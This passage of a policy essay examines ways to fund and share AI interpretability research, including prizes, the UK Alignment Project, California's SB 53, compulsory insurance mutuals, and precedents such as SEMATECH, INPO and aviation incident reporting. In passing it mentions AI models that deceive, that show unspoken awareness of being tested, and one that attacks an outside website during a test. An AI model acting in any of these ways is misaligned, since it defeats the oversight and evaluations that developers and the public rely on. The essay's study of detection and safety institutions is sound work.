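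Prizes suit the search for a new method, where one success is enough for everyone. In the earlier example of a test for deception, an attempt cost 2.5 and had a 30% chance of success, and only one firm tried although all four should have. Suppose a government offers a prize of 8 and draws lots if several firms succeed. If three firms are already trying, a fourth has a 19% chance of winning, worth about 1.5 to it. Its attempt also raises the chance that somebody finds the test by about 10 percentage points, worth another 1.0 to it. The two gains together just cover the cost, so all four try. But the organisers need a way to tell whether a test works. They could try it on models with planted flaws, though they might then reward a method that misses flaws that arise naturally.

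The Federation of American Scientists memo also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, for example by counting the risk of not understanding a system as part of its price. If an agency added $5 million to a $100 million bid for an opaque model, a competitor with better interpretability could win at $104 million. That would give companies a strong commercial reason to invest in interpretability, but the winner would also want to keep its methods secret. Such a preference would also require ranking companies' interpretability efforts, which the memo acknowledges nobody can yet do.

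### Public funds, company money and charity

The Alignment Project, the £27 million British pool that OpenAI has paid into, is a fund of this kind, though it supports alignment research in general. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners later added the rest. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it, alongside charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average grant was about £450,000.

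The institute describes three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language people can follow. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method that should have more predictable outcomes. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying rules and incentives for AI systems. None of these projects is strictly interpretability research, but all three aim to make AI systems easier to understand or predict.

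An outside body chooses the projects, so no company has to trust a competitor with its money. But companies can still free ride by staying out, and Google, Meta and xAI are not listed as funders. The Frontier Model Forum's fund has the same weakness, because its members decide each time whether to give more.

The Alignment Project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, as DIGIT reported at the launch. If an H100 processor costs £2 an hour (an illustrative price), the full amount would pay for about 650 cross-layer transcoders for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, at 3,844 hours each. Credits let outsiders do research that only companies could otherwise afford, but they don't help with closed models, because outsiders can't access the weights.

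Public money can also be unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute first said applications for another funding round would open in the summer of 2026. In a later version of its *The Alignment Project* page, it said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A laboratory can't easily hire people for long-term work on that basis.

Philanthropy has provided less money than one might expect. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) Donors get the most for their money by funding work that companies wouldn't have paid for, such as Neuronpedia. The risk is that a few donors decide which approaches survive, and that a project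 can collapse when one of them withdraws its support.

### Making companies say what they do

A disclosure rule produces no new research, but it can spread what companies already know. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards against them. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, and from 2027 the state is due to publish anonymised summaries. (The same law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would need separate funding.)

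If one developer discloses that it checks every new model for unspoken awareness of being tested, its competitors learn that the check is possible and apparently worthwhile, and journalists can ask them why they don't do it. Requiring every developer to report also protects careful companies, because their embarrassing reports look less unusual.

However, knowing that a check exists is much less useful than knowing how to do it, and SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets. A duty to report findings can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every company to list the internal checks it ran on a model, or to state that it ran none.

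Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion. Bad publicity is probably a greater threat to such a company than the fine. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full name mentions transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

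### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could force developers to pay for joint research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that the few leading developers should have to buy cover of about $2 billion or more against specific catastrophes, such as critical infrastructure failure. They could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse so much unfamiliar risk, Trout wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

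A mutual would have a reason to fund research that none of its members would fund alone. Suppose five developers each carry $2 billion of cover, and a new detection method costs $20 million to develop and stays useful for a year. If it lowers each developer's chance of a full claim by 0.3 percentage points, it saves each of them $6 million on average. No single developer would pay $20 million for that, but the mutual would save $30 million on average, so it should fund the method.

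The mutual would still undervalue protection against the worst accidents, because it would pay only $2 billion for a disaster that did $200 billion of damage. Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new designs unrelated to their customers' current products. Trout thinks they would fund dangerous-capability tests and methods of controlling untrustworthy AI, but lists interpretability only as a possibility.

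Insurers' incentives also depend on liability law. Courts usually judge negligence by what is normal in an industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may not want normal practice to improve, because a higher standard would expose more of its customers to claims. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can do much for AI safety, and their research on cyber insurance found that insurers struggled to assess individual companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe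 bonds instead, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) still prefers compulsory insurance to auditors the developers choose, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

Trout replies that governments would find the risk just as hard to judge, and that an insurer can require particular safeguards even when it can't calculate a precise premium. This is a fair defence of using insurance to enforce known precautions. It is less convincing as a case for using insurance to fund interpretability, because an insurer that can't estimate the risk also can't tell how much a new detection method reduces it.

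### Four precedents

Other industries have pooled research or safety information under quite different conditions.

| Case | Participants | Who could apply pressure | What prompted it | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, 1987 | 14 American chip makers | The Defense Department, which paid about half | Japanese competition | Chip designs |
| Nuclear operators' institute, 1979 | Every American nuclear operator | A federal regulator and an insurer | The Three Mile Island accident | Costs and power sales |
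| Human Genome Project, 1990 | Publicly funded laboratories in several countries | Their funders | A shared scientific goal | Very little |
| American aviation reporting, 1976 | Pilots, later whole airlines | A federal regulator | A crash after an unshared warning | Fares and commercial plans |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps ten companies | No dedicated American regulator | Security incidents, but no single disaster | Unreleased models and much else |

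### SEMATECH and the $300 million

SEMATECH was a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year. Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. More than half of SEMATECH's technical staff came from member companies and worked at its Texas laboratory for 6 to 30 months at a time.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two reasons why companies might join SEMATECH. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it let them share experiments that each would otherwise have done alone. The study compared members with other American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's usual spending, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership seemed to reduce members' research spending by about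 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year.

Their model also shows how a consortium can pay off even if each member finds little of its work useful. Let θ be the amount of its own research that a member can drop for each dollar the consortium spends. With 14 members that each pay 1% of sales, and a government that matches every dollar, total spending per member falls by

(14 × 2 × θ − 1)% of sales

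A fall of 1.4% gives a θ of about 0.09, so each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or about $1.20 across all 14.

The evidence for the $300 million is weaker than it appears. Only 6 of the 14 members were in the sample. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, could not reproduce many of the results, even with data from Irwin and Klenow. One estimate of how much membership had cut spending shrank from about 1% of sales to 0.01%. Estimates that gave more weight to large firms still showed a fall, but when Flamm and Wang used a statistically safer method, they could no longer rule out that SEMATECH had no effect. Membership therefore seems more likely to have reduced spending than raised it, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

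They also disagreed about what a fall would mean for public funding. Irwin and Klenow argued that companies need no subsidy to share work that saves them money. Flamm and Wang replied that shared work can make further private research worthwhile, and that a fall doesn't prove that the knowledge stayed within the consortium. When government funding ended in 1996, the members carried on and paid more than before, which suggests that they found the consortium useful.

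Growth in members' budgets is therefore a poor measure of an interpretability consortium's success. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped writing separate versions of the same tracing code, they would spend less and know just as much. But their spending would also fall if each left the work to the others. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to measure what the companies can do, such as how many planted flaws their teams find before and after joining.

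Like the chip makers, AI developers are few and rich, and they fear foreign competition. But the chip makers could improve production equipment together without showing one another their chip designs. The nearest equivalents to that equipment in interpretability are free software, benchmarks and methods that researchers can test on open-weight models. A detector for an unreleased model is much closer to a chip design.

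SEMATECH also had trouble with its membership. Three companies left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had drifted from developing manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment makers. Smaller firms said that they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Equipment makers initially had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines they had developed with SEMATECH's help, but the consortium suspended that rule in 1991 after fierce criticism. An AI consortium that kept its tools for members would probably face the same complaints, and Aidan Gomez has already made similar ones about the planned standards authority.

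### How nuclear operators police one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 convinced American utilities that one company's accident could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Teams of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the plant's chief executive then privately receives a grade for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

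Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own, uses INPO's inspection reports when it sets premiums, so the grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. A utility must belong to INPO to buy the mutual's policies, so suspension would make a plant hard to insure. By 2007 INPO had never had to suspend a member. INPO could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a case in which INPO forced out a plant owner's top two executives by passing damaging information to the commission.

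Insurance alone had not led the utilities to regulate themselves effectively. Before 1979, an ordinary insurance company already covered their liability, and the law required them to help pay for one another's major accidents, though only after an accident happened. Trout notes that the utilities formed a mutual and an effective system of self-regulation only after Three Mile Island.

Safety improved greatly over the following decades. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2007 most plants had none, and the median output was above 91%. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate its influence from that of government regulation, better equipment and experience. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's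 lid by the time workers found it in 2002.

Even so, INPO is respected enough that others want to copy it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a co-chairman of the presidential commission said the commission might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

AI developers also share a reputation, but they lack most of what makes INPO effective. They have no common insurer and no federal regulator that could close them down. They also have no measure like the emergency shutdown, which every plant can count in the same way. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO's members can compare each reactor with the rest of the industry on a common set of indicators. A count of deceptive acts by two AI models would depend heavily on who did the counting. Utilities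 in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so a plant manager who helped another plant rarely helped a competitor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often sell to the same customers.

Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others thought it was too early to join or worried that the system didn't suit small reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was planning fewer inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. If governments inspect less because established companies police themselves well, a new company that stays outside the system may get too little supervision from anyone. That would be a serious problem in AI, where new developers keep appearing.

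### Releasing the genome every day

The Human Genome Project shared its results much faster than scientists usually do. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid laboratories in several countries to read the three billion letters of human DNA. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the laboratories' leaders agreed to put the sequence into public databases as they assembled it, ideally every day, without waiting to publish papers or seek patents. The funders made rapid release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that withheld data risked losing its funding.

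The rule reduced duplication, because laboratories could see what others had already done. It didn't bind Celera, a private company that joined the race in 1998 and sold access to its data. Celera could use everything the public laboratories released, but they could not use its data on the same terms.

The economist Heidi Williams used the rivalry to measure the effect of openness. She compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and briefly protected, with genes that had been public from the start. Later research and product development on Celera's genes were about 20 to 30% lower, although the protection lasted two years at most. This is unusually good evidence that even brief restrictions can slow later work.

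A funder could easily apply the rule to interpretability research on open-weight models by requiring anyone who trains a transcoder with public money to post it within a few days. The rule would not cover the companies' own work, because the companies don't depend on grants. Dictionaries for different AI models also don't fit together the way the genome laboratories' pieces did, because those laboratories were all reading essentially the same genome.

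### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The US government set up a national reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes what others can learn from. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation usually escapes a penalty. Since 2007, a second programme has pooled data from airlines' flight recorders and safety reports at MITRE, a nonprofit. An airline can compare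 its rate of badly controlled landing approaches, for example, with the industry average, but it can't look up a specific competitor's rate.

A joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators set out in the late 1990s to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% within ten years. The risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Shared data helped the team choose its priorities, but newer aircraft and better cockpit warning systems also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from sharing data.

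This would be the easiest of the four precedents for AI developers to copy. A report that a model attacked an outside website during a test wouldn't have to reveal how the company trained the model. Developers could add which internal features were active at the time, so that others would know what to look for in their own models. They would need legal protection for honest reports and an organisation that, like NASA, can't punish them. They would also need common definitions, but AI researchers still disagree about what counts as deception, whereas airlines can agree on what counts as a badly controlled landing approach.

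Somebody also has to act on the reports. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that records from before the crash showed more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport since October 2021, but nobody had acted on the pattern in time.
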